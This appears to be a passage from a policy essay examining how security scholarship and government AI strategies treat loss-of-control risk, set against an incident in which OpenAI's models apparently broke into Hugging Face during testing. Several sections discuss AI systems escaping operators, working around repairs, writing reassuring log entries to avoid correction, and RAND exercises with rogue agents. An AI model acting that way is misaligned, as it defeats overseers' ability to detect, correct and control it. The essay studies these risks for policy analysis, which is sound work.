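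Bode's remedies do fit the case. She wants users to be able to cross-check and challenge these systems' outputs, and she wants records that carry concerns up and down the chain of command. The analyst's note was such a record. The AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026), a toolkit Bode's team wrote with 49 outside participants, extends such measures over nine stages of a system's life, from before development to retirement. It defines human agency as the capacity to foresee what a system will do, decide how to respond in good time, and act in a way that affects its use. By that definition, the reviewers at Minab had lost some of their agency before they looked at the target, because they couldn't foresee what the strike would hit.

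### Danger without a rogue system

Researchers on structural risk, the category that Zwetsloot and Dafoe set beside misuse and accidents, study the pressures that lead to a decision as well as the decision itself. *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) opens with a US Air Force colonel's 2023 account of a simulation in which a drone attacked its own operator for getting in its way. The story spread worldwide before the Air Force explained that it was a thought experiment. Kilian thinks such stories focus attention on the end of a causal chain, and would rather know why somebody put an unsafe drone into service.

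Sometimes social pressure comes first, as when competition leads a company to release a misaligned model before testing it properly. In other cases the process starts with technology, such as a new hacking ability that favours attackers and makes rival governments more nervous. Kilian worries most about feedback loops, in which pressure and technology keep making each other worse.

Suppose a defence ministry uses AI to flag suspicious troop movements. In a typical month it raises a hundred alerts, ten of them false, and busy analysts catch five of the false ones. The other five are archived as real threats, and engineers use the archive to train the next version. That version raises more false alerts like those five, and the analysts question fewer of them because they have seen so many similar alerts recorded as real. The ministry also sends out patrols in response to the alerts. The neighbouring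 country sees the patrols and moves its own troops, so some of the next alerts are true.

Nobody in this example misused the system, and it wasn't trying to deceive anyone. The ministry's officials still make every decision, but they choose from fewer and fewer options. Kilian expects this wherever organisations feed a system's past outputs back into it. Project Ploughshares' *The Autonomous Conductor?* calls a similar effect on commanders "cognitive compression".

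Kilian recommends studying such loops with scenarios and simulations, since they are hard to see in any one incident. But one can always find an earlier cause, and Kilian admits that deciding which cause came first is something of a chicken-and-egg problem. Kilian also considers structural dynamics a more pressing danger than accidents or malicious users, and scenarios alone can't establish that. Measurement would help. A ministry could track how often its analysts reject the AI's advice, although a falling rate might mean either that the analysts had become less critical or that the advice had improved. Planting known errors among the alerts and counting how many the analysts catch would distinguish the two.

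### Power without a throne

Srivastava and Bullock (2024), in *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty*, apply the idea of shared agency to world politics as a whole. They criticise recent surveys of AI and international politics for concentrating on states, and offer a taxonomy that also includes companies and AI agents. It distinguishes three kinds of power. Instrumental power is direct influence that others can observe. Structural power comes from occupying a position that others have to work around, and discursive power from shaping what people want or consider normal. Srivastava and Bullock look for each kind in violence, markets and rights. Some of their examples are:

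| | Instrumental | Structural | Discursive |
|---|---|---|---|
| **States** | Autonomous weapons | Surveillance that makes a population easier to govern | Propaganda tailored to each reader |
| **Companies** | AI that monitors employees | Control of scarce computing power | Doorbell cameras that make watching the neighbours seem normal |
| **AI agents** | Algorithms that buy and sell shares | Planning that displaces human judgment | A belief that automated decisions are neutral |

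Srivastava and Bullock expect companies to cooperate and compete with states rather than replace them. They compare AI agents to bureaucracies and international organisations, whose goals also don't quite match those of the people inside them. They mention the 2010 Flash Crash, when the Dow Jones index briefly fell about 1,000 points and high-speed trading algorithms probably played a large part. They also discuss misalignment and allow that AI agents might pursue goals that neither governments nor companies control.

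The bottom row of the taxonomy is the least convincing. A company that controls scarce computer chips can use that position to get what it wants. But a trading algorithm can move a market without gaining anything it could use later, and people may consider automation neutral without any AI system having persuaded them. In the last two cases, "power" means little more than having effects. The taxonomy gives researchers a good list of places to look for power, but it doesn't show that AI agents already hold it in the way that companies do.

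### Whom to blame and whom to deter

Security theorists worry that the idea of distributed agency could let a general excuse the Minab strike by saying that a network did it. A set of relationships is hard to prosecute or deter, because a court needs a defendant and deterrence requires someone to threaten. Bode accepts that the legal problem is serious, because international law assumes that a human being will answer for each decision.

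Erskine replies that people who act together each remain fully responsible for their own contribution, rather than for a share of a fixed total, and that none of this responsibility passes to the machine. If AI makes an army better at checking its targets, we should expect more of the army. *Automation, Co-Agency, and Distributed Responsibility* (Kropp and Renner, 2026), which is about therapy, goes further and treats responsible action as something that people and machines produce jointly. Erskine's version is more useful to a court, which can't punish software. Tracing the whole network behind a decision can also prevent the injustice Bode calls attention to with the term "moral crumple zone", where the last human in the chain takes the blame for a decision they barely influenced.

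State-centrism works well for deterrence because a government answers for its armed forces however they divide up their work. Klare cites a New York Times report that investigators had found the United States responsible for the Minab strike, a finding that did not require apportioning blame between a database and an officer. But automation changes when a threat has to be made. If a government has automated its response to cyberattacks, threatening it during a crisis may be too late, so its rivals would have to influence the earlier decision to automate. ANU's *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making* (2025) treats displaced human judgement as a possible problem for deterrence theory, though one of its briefs discusses the benefits AI might bring in a nuclear crisis.

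### Cash machines and escape artists

Those who worry about loss of control object that the term "actant" covers both a cash machine and the models that broke into Hugging Face. A cash machine or a faulty brake stays fixed once repaired, but a misaligned system may work around the repair. Using the same term for both can make a misaligned system seem like just another faulty machine.

Scholars of networks and structural risk can reply that the July intrusion had many human causes, including OpenAI's own choices about the test. Kilian's work also helps explain why companies might release misaligned systems. But these arguments are mostly about how a system gets loose. What it then pursues and how it reacts to being stopped matter a great deal, and studying the organisation that built it won't reveal either.

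The remedies have the same gap. Bode's feedback channels and records work well if the software has no reason to avoid correction, but an agent that does have one might write reassuring entries in the log. The AutoPractices Project says that its practices reflect current technology and that AI agents will probably require changes to some of them.

Its definition of human agency still fits both kinds of failure. The reviewers at Minab couldn't foresee what the strike would hit, and OpenAI's staff couldn't decide or act until they noticed the July intrusion. An up-to-date database might have saved the school, while OpenAI needed a way to notice what its models were doing. With a more deceptive system, it would also need evidence the system couldn't tamper with.

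## How commissions and government strategies describe AI risk

Officials who draft security strategies seldom discuss whether a machine can be an agent. But they have to state what might go wrong and which department should respond, and a reader can usually infer from this what they think AI is. A simple way to do so is to note, for each danger, who acts, who suffers and what remedy the drafters propose. The actor could be a rival state, a non-state group such as a criminal gang, a developer, an AI system, or nobody.

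### Three passages

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which advised Congress and the president, published its final report in 2021. The first chapter, *Emerging Threats in the AI Era*, warns that AI will make cyberattacks faster, stealthier and more persistent. It presents America's adversaries as the attackers and American companies, agencies and infrastructure as the victims. The commission recommended cyber defences that use AI and a joint centre for planning cyber operations.

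President Biden's security memorandum of October 2024 is harder to classify. According to the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), AI could threaten national security if misused, so the actor is an unnamed misuser. The next sentence says harm could also occur "even without malicious intent" if AI systems and processes lack protections, which points to developers and operators. Further on, Biden ordered tests of whether AI models could "autonomously carry out malicious behavior". Here the AI system is the actor, but the phrase doesn't specify whose malice is involved. It covers a model that attacks a hospital because a criminal told it to, and it might also cover one that does so for reasons nobody gave it. The fairest classification is probably "AI system, possibly on somebody's orders".

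The Trump White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (July 2025) acknowledges that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood" and that this makes the systems hard to predict. The actor is an AI system doing something unexpected, but the harm the plan describes is that the government will find it difficult to use advanced AI in defence and other work where lives are at stake. The plan proposes a research programme, led by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control, and resistance to attack. Someone worried about loss of control would ask for much the same research. A government can therefore fund a remedy without naming the danger, which is a reason to record the two separately.

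Careful readers could disagree about the memorandum and the plan. Their readings would also leave out any classified material, including an annex to Biden's memorandum that covers adversaries' use of AI, among other topics.

### Washington, 2021 to 2026

The NSCAI listed five threats: AI-assisted propaganda, the harvesting of personal data, cyberattacks, attacks on AI systems themselves, and biotechnology. It wrote that all five had been, or soon would be, "developed and used against the United States". The list reflects the commission's definition of a threat, given in a footnote, as "an adversary capability paired with a vulnerability" that can lead to harm. By that definition, the models that broke into Hugging Face were not a threat, because there was no adversary, and at most they revealed a vulnerability.

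Even the category the commission called "adversarial AI" is about people tampering with AI, for example by inserting bad examples into its training data. The commission cited a survey in which only three of 28 organisations had the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. It wanted permanent red teams, testers who attack a system to find its weaknesses, to try to make AI systems "violate rules for appropriate behavior". Such a team might well find a misaligned system too, although it would not be looking for one.

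NSCAI's *The Final Report* later discusses AI that behaves badly. In the chapter *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, the commission warned that if AI systems often fail to work as designed, or are unpredictable in harmful ways, "leaders will not adopt them, operators will not use them". This is a fair prediction, but the harm it describes is underuse. Another of the report's sixteen chapters covers autonomous weapons and the strategic risks they bring. There, the commission asked the United States to affirm that only human beings may authorise the use of nuclear weapons. It therefore considered accidents and escalation, but in the context of war between states.

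The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which also advises Congress, went much further in November 2024. The first of its 32 recommendations was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. The commission described AGI as systems that are at least as good as people in every cognitive domain and would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task".

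The obvious danger behind the recommendation, though it doesn't state one, is that China will develop artificial general intelligence first. The remedy is for the United States to develop it before China does. Congress would fund this through multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. Readers scrutinised these terms in *U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* (2024), a forum thread. A journalist who writes The Obsolete Newsletter called the evidence behind the proposal "threadbare". Axios (2025) interviewed two of the commissioners and reported that Washington had a bipartisan desire to outcompete China and little intention of regulating the AI industry.

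The recommendation defines a system as smarter than every living general and engineer, then, oddly, proposes acquiring it as one would acquire a bomber. It does not address what the system might do once acquired. The original Manhattan Project was more careful on this point, since its physicists calculated whether an atomic explosion could ignite the atmosphere.

Biden's memorandum, issued a month earlier, comes closest of the American documents to treating AI systems as a danger in themselves. Its definition of AI safety includes protection against "accidents, and unintended behavior". It directed the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute to build a lasting capacity to test frontier models for risks including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and "system autonomy". Within 180 days, the institute was to try to test at least two models before their release, if the companies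 agreed.

The memorandum does much more about the other risks on that list. Biden gave the National Security Agency (NSA) 120 days to develop rapid classified testing for cyber threats, and gave the Energy Department the same time to work towards it for nuclear and radiological threats. Several departments had 210 days to draw up a plan for classified tests on chemical and biological weapons. No department was given a comparable task for autonomy. The memorandum lists five topics for official guidance to developers, of which three concern misuse and two are general advice about testing and managing risk. It also lists nine risks from the government's own use of AI, including automation bias and poor performance, but a system that resists correction is not among them. In all, autonomy takes up a few phrases in more than twenty pages. The memorandum sets deadlines for its measures but does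 not specify any funding.

The introduction to Trump's Action Plan says that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. CNAS's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) reprinted it with comments from the think tank's researchers. Of the plan's thirty headings, one includes the DARPA programme on interpretability and control, and another covers emergency response "if systems fail". The plan lists the security risks of frontier models as cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, and new security vulnerabilities. It doesn't list loss of control, although Jim Mitre of RAND had told a Senate subcommittee four months earlier that AGI might become an independent actor.

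The plan comes close to the idea when it calls for officials to look for "backdoors and other malicious behavior" in adversaries' AI systems. It treats misbehavior by a Chinese model as a security threat, presumably because somebody in China may have arranged it, but treats the same behavior in an American model as a research problem. The plan also promotes a "try-first" culture across American industry and lists distrust of AI among the things that slow its adoption.

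In June 2026 Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which mentions neither accidents nor loss of control. The actors it names are "external threats", "adversaries" and criminals. A model counts as a "covered frontier model" based only on its hacking ability, and the director of the NSA decides which models qualify. Developers may voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and the order rules out any compulsory licence. It also directs the budget office to check whether existing grant programmes have money available for finding software flaws.

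The House Republican Policy Committee (2026), summarising the order, wrote that these systems can "carry out complex cyber operations with minimal human input". The order still treats such an operation as a crime that someone has committed, and directs prosecutors to prioritise cases against "anyone who utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer".

The order can be tested against an incident from the following month, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Its section on crime fits the incident badly, because nobody told the models to break in, and the main federal hacking law punishes people who do so knowingly or intentionally. The voluntary framework wasn't due until the beginning of August, and it concerns access shortly before release, whereas these models got out during OpenAI's own testing. The NSA's benchmark would have been more useful. It measures hacking skill,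 which is what got the models out, so a government thinking only about criminals might still have marked them as models to watch.

The list of things the government wanted to test for got shorter between 2024 and 2026. In the 2024 memorandum, it included cyberattacks, biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and autonomy. The 2025 Action Plan dropped autonomy and listed cyberattacks, weapons and security vulnerabilities. The 2026 order listed only cyberattacks, but this last change may mean less than it seems to, because the order is mainly about cybersecurity and doesn't cancel the wider testing in the Action Plan.

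### Beijing, NATO and London

China's State Council published a plan for AI in July 2017 that aimed to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The plan described AI as a new focus of international competition, much as the United States did later. The dangers it identified are mostly domestic, such as lost jobs, invasions of privacy, and problems for law and social ethics. Most of these don't involve anyone intending harm. The plan also called for AI to be safe, reliable and controllable. The significance of "controllable" is unclear, because Chinese officials often use the word for technology that doesn't depend on foreign suppliers.

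A Chinese standards committee has been much more explicit about loss of control. Its 2024 AI Safety Governance Framework included the possibility that AI systems might one day acquire resources, copy themselves and try to take control from humans. The second version, from September 2025, made preventing loss of control a guiding principle. The framework is guidance and has no budget. It also differs in kind from an American order on cybersecurity, since people who write technical standards routinely think about malfunctions. China's 2017 plan and Trump's Action Plan are more comparable, and neither treats loss of control as a danger in its own right.

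NATO adopted an AI strategy in 2021 with six principles for responsible use. One of them, "governability", requires that people be able to disengage or switch off a system that shows unintended behaviour. The actor in this case is an ally's own AI system. The strategy treats the requirement as good engineering practice for equipment the allies have chosen to use, which is sensible as long as someone notices the behaviour in time.

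The British government changed its emphasis within about eighteen months. Its National Security Strategy of June 2025 was mainly about hostile states. Later that year, the head of MI5, the domestic security service, used his annual lecture to warn about AI that no enemy controls. Lord Fairfax of Cameron quoted him in the House of Lords on "non-human, autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control" (Hansard, 2026). Fairfax had help with his speech from ControlAI, a group that works on the issue. MI5 mainly deals with spies and terrorists, so one would not expect it to look for dangers that have no human adversary behind them. But the warning was about "potential future risks", and the lecture did not commit the government to any action.

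On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, made it government policy to seek international agreement on four guardrails for AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) describes a "dangerous tipping point" at which AI systems "could build themselves without human control". The first guardrail is that "AI does what we want", and that people can tell when it is going wrong and step in. The others are openness about risks and incidents, checks by independent experts, and public confidence that AI serves good ends and stays out of the hands of bad actors. Burnham wants other governments to accept the guardrails in a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. He will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

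Burnham had also asked the country's AI Security Institute to publish its briefing letter to him. According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute wrote that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems.

The same statement also covers an ordinary cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions the week before. Burnham said the speed and nature of the attack suggested that AI tools had helped. The firmest measures in the statement address this kind of attack. The government will pass a bill that requires essential services to report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours and fines those that cut corners. Burnham asked AI companies to be transparent, but nothing in the statement would legally oblige them to report that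 they had lost control of a model.

The Budget had provided another £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. This money is harder to divide because the statement doesn't break it down, and testing frontier AI includes testing whether it would help criminals. Some of the money will probably go on studying loss of control, but that could be most of the testing budget or a small part of it.

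### The documents side by side

The table's entries are interpretations of the documents. Several are considerably simplified, and the row for the US-China commission covers only its recommendation on AGI.

| Document | Who acts | Who suffers | Main remedies | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's AI plan, 2017 | Mostly nobody | Workers, citizens, social order | Laws, ethics rules, supervision | Only the wish that AI be "controllable" |
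| NSCAI, 2021 | Rival states and non-state adversaries | The United States | Defences, research, red teams | Not among the five threats; unreliable AI discourages adoption |
| NATO's AI strategy, 2021 | Adversaries; the allies' own AI systems | The allies | Principles for responsible use | Unnamed, but people must be able to switch systems off |
| US-China commission, 2024 | China, by implication | The United States | Build AGI first, with long contracts for companies | Absent |
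| Security memorandum, 2024 | Competitors, misusers, developers, perhaps AI systems | The United States, individuals, democracy | Testing, guidance, faster adoption | A few phrases; voluntary tests of autonomy; no sum |
| Action Plan, 2025 | Rival states, malicious users, unpredictable AI systems | The United States and its allies | Faster adoption, export controls, evaluations | Unnamed; a DARPA programme on control; no sum |
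| China's safety framework, 2025 | Misusers, developers, AI systems | Citizens, society, humanity | Technical and administrative safeguards | A guiding principle; not binding |
| Executive order, 2026 | Adversaries and criminals | American networks and companies | Cyber defence, voluntary access, prosecution | Absent |
| Burnham's statement, 2026 | AI systems; hackers | The public, the world | An international compact, standards, cyber law | The main danger; an unknown share of £500 million |

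The last column matters most here, and it doesn't divide neatly by country. One American president ordered tests of autonomy in 2024, but his successor's 2026 order left them out. The column also doesn't divide by how seriously the drafters take AI. The US-China commission expected more from AI than almost anyone else in the table, yet it left loss of control out of its proposal.

A table of dangers also leaves out what its drafters take for granted. In *Talking AI into Being* (2022), Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach closely read the national AI strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany. They found that all four governments presented AI as inevitable and hugely disruptive, but that each described a quite different future society, one that suited its own politics and economy. Bareis and Katzenbach argue that such documents help bring about the future they describe by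 steering money and attention towards it.

Bareis and Katzenbach's finding about inevitability is relevant to the table's remedies. If AI is coming whatever anyone does, a government can defend against it, test it, speed it up or regulate it, but it can hardly decide to do without some part of it. None of the remedies in the table is to leave a particular kind of system unbuilt. Even Burnham, who believes the world is nearing a tipping point, asked that humans keep control of self-improving AI and did not ask companies to stop working on it. Bareis and Katzenbach studied only four general AI strategies, all from before the present generation of AI agents, so their work can't show whether security documents of the 2020s follow the same pattern, though the table suggests that many do.

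### Whether a security strategy should cover it

There is a good case for focusing these documents on adversaries. Security strategies exist to deal with them, and Congress told the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) to address "the national security and defense needs of the United States". Adversaries are also a special kind of problem because they watch what a government does and change their plans in response. Other government departments deal with faulty products.

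Security strategies have covered dangers without an adversary for years. Biden's 2022 National Security Strategy put climate change and communicable disease at the core of national security, alongside competition with China and Russia. Britain's 2025 strategy pays much attention to hostile states, but it also came with £1 billion for biosecurity centres meant to deal with natural outbreaks and accidents as well as attacks.

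When Covid-19 arrived, the NSCAI set up special projects on AI and pandemics and published white papers about them. The Future of Life Institute (2020) and two partner organisations applauded this and urged the commission to include pandemics and other "non-traditional" concerns in its final report. The report's chapter on threats mentions Covid as a reminder of what a contagious pathogen can do, but its discussion of disease is mostly about what an adversary might do, with examples such as pathogens engineered with AI and the genetic data held by a Chinese company.

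Pandemics and floods, which were included, had killed people by 2021, whereas no AI system had escaped human control. This difference excuses the commission for not treating loss of control as an urgent problem, but it doesn't quite explain why the commission left it out. The same chapter warns of a pathogen designed to target people with a particular genetic profile, which hadn't happened either. The commission was willing to include a danger without a precedent if an adversary was behind it.

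The defence that loss of control is another department's responsibility is weakest for the Action Plan, which isn't a security strategy and gives instructions to nearly every department. It covers the training of electricians, forged evidence in court and genome sequencing on federal land. A better defence is that the DARPA programme deals with loss of control under another name, though how good that defence is depends on how much money DARPA puts into the part about control.

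Security officials could account for loss of control by extending methods they already use. They break risk down into threat, vulnerability and consequence, and they usually judge a threat by an opponent's capability and intent. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) keeps that scheme and adds control as a third factor alongside capability and intent. Its section on who generates AI-related threats is followed by one on AI as a threat actor.

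## Whether the framing causes the omission

Many of the theories and official documents described so far leave out the possibility that an AI system might itself be the danger, and most of the people who wrote them think of AI as something that states use. The omission may come from specialization rather than from that assumption, just as heart surgeons publish very little about broken legs because legs are outside their field.

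If the framing causes the omission, the same scholars, with the same evidence and funders, would have written more about misaligned AI had they started from other assumptions. Nobody can test this directly, but we can examine how particular texts come to leave out the danger, and whether work by people who reject the framing leaves it out too.

### What the field writes about

In *AI Technologies and International Relations* (2024), Bode reviewed international relations scholarship on AI and found four main themes: the balance of power, disinformation, governance and ethics. Work on the balance of power comes mostly from strategic studies, where Bode found two views of technology. Some scholars are instrumentalists, who take limited interest in the tools themselves, while others think technology develops by its own logic and governments can only adapt to it. Strategic scholars in general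 saw no pressing need for new concepts for AI.

So far this supports the critics. But Bode also described three newer lines of research, in which scholars rethink what technology is, challenge the idea of an AI arms race, or look beyond the great powers to technology companies and the Global South. Many of these scholars reject the tool framing or state-centrism, yet AI systems that work against their operators are not among their main themes either. If the framing were the main obstacle, the scholars who rejected it should have been the first to take up the subject.

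A list of themes is admittedly a coarse measure. Somebody who writes about governance may well worry about losing control of AI, and Bode mentions an international principle that AI systems should stay safe even under adverse conditions. Her review also came out before AI agents could do very much. (She borrows a definition of AI from the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, as the attempt to build machines that can do more than people programmed them to do, which leaves plenty of room for misbehaviour.)

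### Three ways to leave something out

An author can limit the scope of a study, as Horowitz did when he confined his 2018 article to narrow AI. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper for OpenAI, was similarly limited to "the consequences of AI for relations between nations". It appeared in February 2026, five months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues interviewed senior figures in national security and a few experts in economics. The 18 people they thank include a former secretary of the navy, a former national security adviser and two former deputies.

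Many interviewees thought the decisive question was whether armed forces could absorb AI at all. Richard Danzig, the former navy secretary, compared them to a person sitting in front of a feast with their jaw wired shut. The interviewees also worried about cyberattacks, biological threats, wars that carry less political risk for politicians, and authoritarian governments using AI for surveillance. Their nearest concern to loss of control was that AI would remove human judgment from critical decisions. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, said leaders were torn between claims that AI "will end the human race" and that it "can't add 4 digit numbers".

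Pruet and colleagues then list twelve technical uncertainties that AI companies could help to resolve, such as whether AI will speed up military science and how long governments will be able to keep secrets. The list doesn't include whether the systems will do what their users want. In the paper's opening example, AI makes research on detecting submarines ten times faster, but Pruet and colleagues don't discuss whether a system that capable would follow instructions. They mention loss of control only in their survey of other people's work, in a sentence about *Superintelligence Strategy*. The interviewees may have said more about it than the paper reports, but they may also have said little because people tend to answer the question they were asked.

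James Fearon limited his scope more openly. In the 2025 volume by Kreps and colleagues, he played down two of the five national security problems that Mitre and Predd of RAND had listed and took two others more seriously. He wrote "I do not have considered views" on the remaining one, artificial entities with their own agency.

An omission that comes from a definition is harder to spot, because an author who defines a danger away never has to mention it. In a footnote, the introduction to the same volume defines "stability" and "instability" as generally referring to conflict between states. On that usage, a runaway AI system that shut down hospitals in a dozen countries would affect stability only if it led to conflict between governments. The editors did not impose this meaning on the contributors, and they acknowledged that AGI might upset economies and institutions without leading to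 war. Ignorance can't explain the usage, since Mitre and Predd were two of the editors.

In a similar footnote, Pruet and colleagues say they use "international security" in a "deliberately broad sense", then define it as peace and stability in relations among states. The American commission that required a threat to have an adversary behind it had excluded runaway AI in much the same way.

Finally, scholars can leave a danger to another field. Pruet and colleagues focus on relations between nations, observing that the large AI companies already concentrate on alignment and safety. Burton thinks security scholars leave too much to other fields and should spend as much time on computer science journals as on their own. His example is data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data that an AI system learns from. Computer scientists had written a great deal about how to do it, but almost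 nobody had written about its political causes and consequences.

Burton's example of data poisoning also counts against blaming the framing. Data poisoning involves a human plan and possibly a hostile state, so it fits the traditional concerns of security scholars. Neither state-centrism nor the tool framing gives them a reason to ignore it, yet the field mostly did. Something else kept scholars away, perhaps the difficulty of the technical papers, and it could have kept them away from misalignment too.

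### What officials do when the culprit is an AI system

RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has run hundreds of "Day After" simulations, which offer a rare chance to watch people work on these problems. In the standard American version, ten to sixteen people spend two hours playing members of the National Security Council's cabinet-level committee, which advises the president. A facilitator plays the national security adviser, and notetakers record the discussion. The players face a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, recommend a response, and then receive a second briefing, in which the crisis has usually worsened.

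The cyberattack exercise that Smith and colleagues ran four times in 2025 had 50 players, of whom 17 were current or former government officials and the rest analysts. In the scenario, the unexplained attack had hit American vehicles, drones, robots and utilities and killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Smith and colleagues summarised the players' main concern as "Who, Exactly, Did This? Was There Any PRC Involvement?" (PRC stands for the People's Republic of China.)

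The players thought that if China was responsible, the incident was an act of war and the United States should forestall Chinese action in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they might want a broad coalition that included China. A rogue AI agent would require rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks. Because these responses conflicted, the players also looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible. They suggested isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of military communications.

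Once the second briefing blamed uncontrolled AI agents, all four groups wanted to strike back but weren't sure how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They asked what the agent might want and how anyone could communicate with it. They also wished that Washington had already set up a back channel to Beijing for this kind of emergency. They still worried about states, and asked for ways to deter any government that might exploit the chaos.

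These players were used to thinking about China, but suspecting China was reasonable given what they knew. Their assumptions didn't stop them from treating an AI system as an opponent once they were told it was one. The exercise can't show whether they would have thought of this unprompted, because rogue agents were already among the possible culprits in the first half. A framing may do the most harm before anyone has identified an AI system as the opponent. In a real crisis there might be no second briefing, and in July Hugging Face learned who the intruders were only because OpenAI came forward.

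Players in other exercises mostly asked for what their scenario called for. Smith and colleagues ran ten sessions for 119 people about a virus that someone had designed with AI and accidentally released, and the players' top priority was better biological surveillance. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes how senior German, Dutch and French officials dealt with a scenario in which criminals were exploiting a government-backed AI model. The officials had no reliable way to assess the model themselves and had to trust what its developer told them, so they wanted independent experts who could test it.

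Independent testing would help against misalignment as well as crime. Britain's AI Security Institute studies loss of control, yet it was a partner in the European exercises, whose scenario was about misuse. Choosing a misuse scenario therefore doesn't show that an organisation has overlooked loss of control.

### Evidence, expertise and demand

Scholars may have ignored runaway AI because there was little evidence of it before 2025. This explains much of the omission in articles from 2018, but much less of it in the 2025 volume, which discusses AGI at length, including whether it could carry out a disarming nuclear strike, even though nobody had built AGI or attempted such a strike.

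People do seem to respond to new evidence. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank best known for its work on Iran, posted an excerpt from The National Interest's article on the escaped OpenAI agents 17 days after OpenAI's announcement. But some security institutes had taken up the subject before the incident. RAND published its emergency plans and its rogue-agent exercise in 2025, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues published their list of warning signs in February 2026.

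A survey of more than 100 American national security professionals, reported in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), also suggests that many had already thought about the danger. The survey closed before that year's incidents, yet 33 per cent of respondents expected AI to operate beyond human control, with no way to regain it, within ten years. They ranked misuse by adversaries as the highest threat, with 72 per cent putting it among their top three. They seem to have given loss of control a lower priority rather than overlooked it.

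People can also believe in a danger but rank it low for reasons unrelated to the tool framing. In the same survey, 87 per cent thought AI could infer sensitive information from openly or commercially available sources, but only 6 per cent named this as a top-three threat, even though an enemy using AI to uncover secrets is a very traditional worry. The respondents weren't a random sample, and the survey was supported by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about the risks of AI, so the percentages may not hold for the whole profession.

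Specialisation explains the omission better than lack of evidence does. Fearon is an expert on war and deterrence, and his silence about artificial entities serves readers better than a guess would. Specialisation becomes a problem when every field assumes that another is handling the issue. Engineers study how to keep a model under control, while strategists study how governments deal with one another. RAND's players wanted to know how to tell a rogue agent from a Chinese attack and what rules should govern fighting it, and neither field is clearly responsible for answering those questions.

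The tool framing can also cause the omission by encouraging specialisation, so the two explanations overlap. Somebody who thinks of a misaligned AI system as a faulty product will naturally leave it to engineers. A researcher who compared only scholars with the same specialism would then miss part of the framing's effect.

Scholars may also have been answering the questions that governments asked them, which were often about China.

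### Institutions that study both

State-centrism and the tool framing do not make it impossible to see loss of control as a risk. RAND and CNAS both spend much of their time on rivalry between governments, yet CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence Security and Stability* project lists "future misalignment or loss of control from agentic AI systems" among the risks it studies, alongside cyber operations and biological weapons.

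CNAS still uses the older framing of AI as a tool of states. The Washington Times (2026) reported in June on a study of Chinese AI in which CNAS warned that the Communist Party treats AI systems as "instruments of political control, economic dominance, and great-power competition". That describes the party's attitude, not necessarily CNAS's, but the danger in the passage is a rival state with a powerful tool. CNAS published its report on sovereign agents a few months later, so one institution can evidently use both framings.

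The same person can also hold both views. Seven months after OpenAI published its interviews, Shanahan helped write the foreword to the full survey report, by Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*. The foreword endorses a call to treat AI as "a strategic environment, not merely a tool to acquire" and warns that experts disagree about whether a loss of control would be visible before it mattered. Shanahan may have changed his mind, but a simpler explanation is that OpenAI's interview was about relations between nations and the survey was about loss of control.

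These examples rule out the strongest claim about the framing, that people who hold it can't see the danger, but it could still make the danger easy to ignore until something draws attention to it. Funding may have done that here. The Future of Life Institute backed the survey, and RAND's work on AGI is partly funded by gifts from donors such as Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, who have long worried about catastrophic risks from AI. RAND says its donors don't influence its findings, but they could still affect which subjects it can afford to study. Nobody knows how much attention these institutions would have paid to loss of control without this funding.

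RAND's researchers also remain quite state-centred when they study runaway AI. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) argue that to benefit from AI, humanity needs both an environment in which people coexist with AI and keep meaningful agency, and enough stability among rivals to make building that environment possible. On this view, relations between states help determine whether anyone can deal with AI systems. State-centrism doesn't seem to keep AI systems off the agenda here, so if either assumption does, it is more likely to be the tool framing.

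### How to find out

Another RAND exercise shows why the question is hard to settle by observation. In the scenario, which Smith and colleagues ran six times, American intelligence reported that China would spend $200 billion to reach AGI within a year. An American company then announced that it had reached AGI and asked the government for support. Players who gave less weight to threats to humanity than to the threat of falling behind China wanted to hold China back or speed up American work. Those who emphasised safety were more willing to give up some advantage for an understanding with Beijing. But a player might have dismissed the threat to humanity because China preoccupied them, or focused on China because they had already judged the other threat unlikely.

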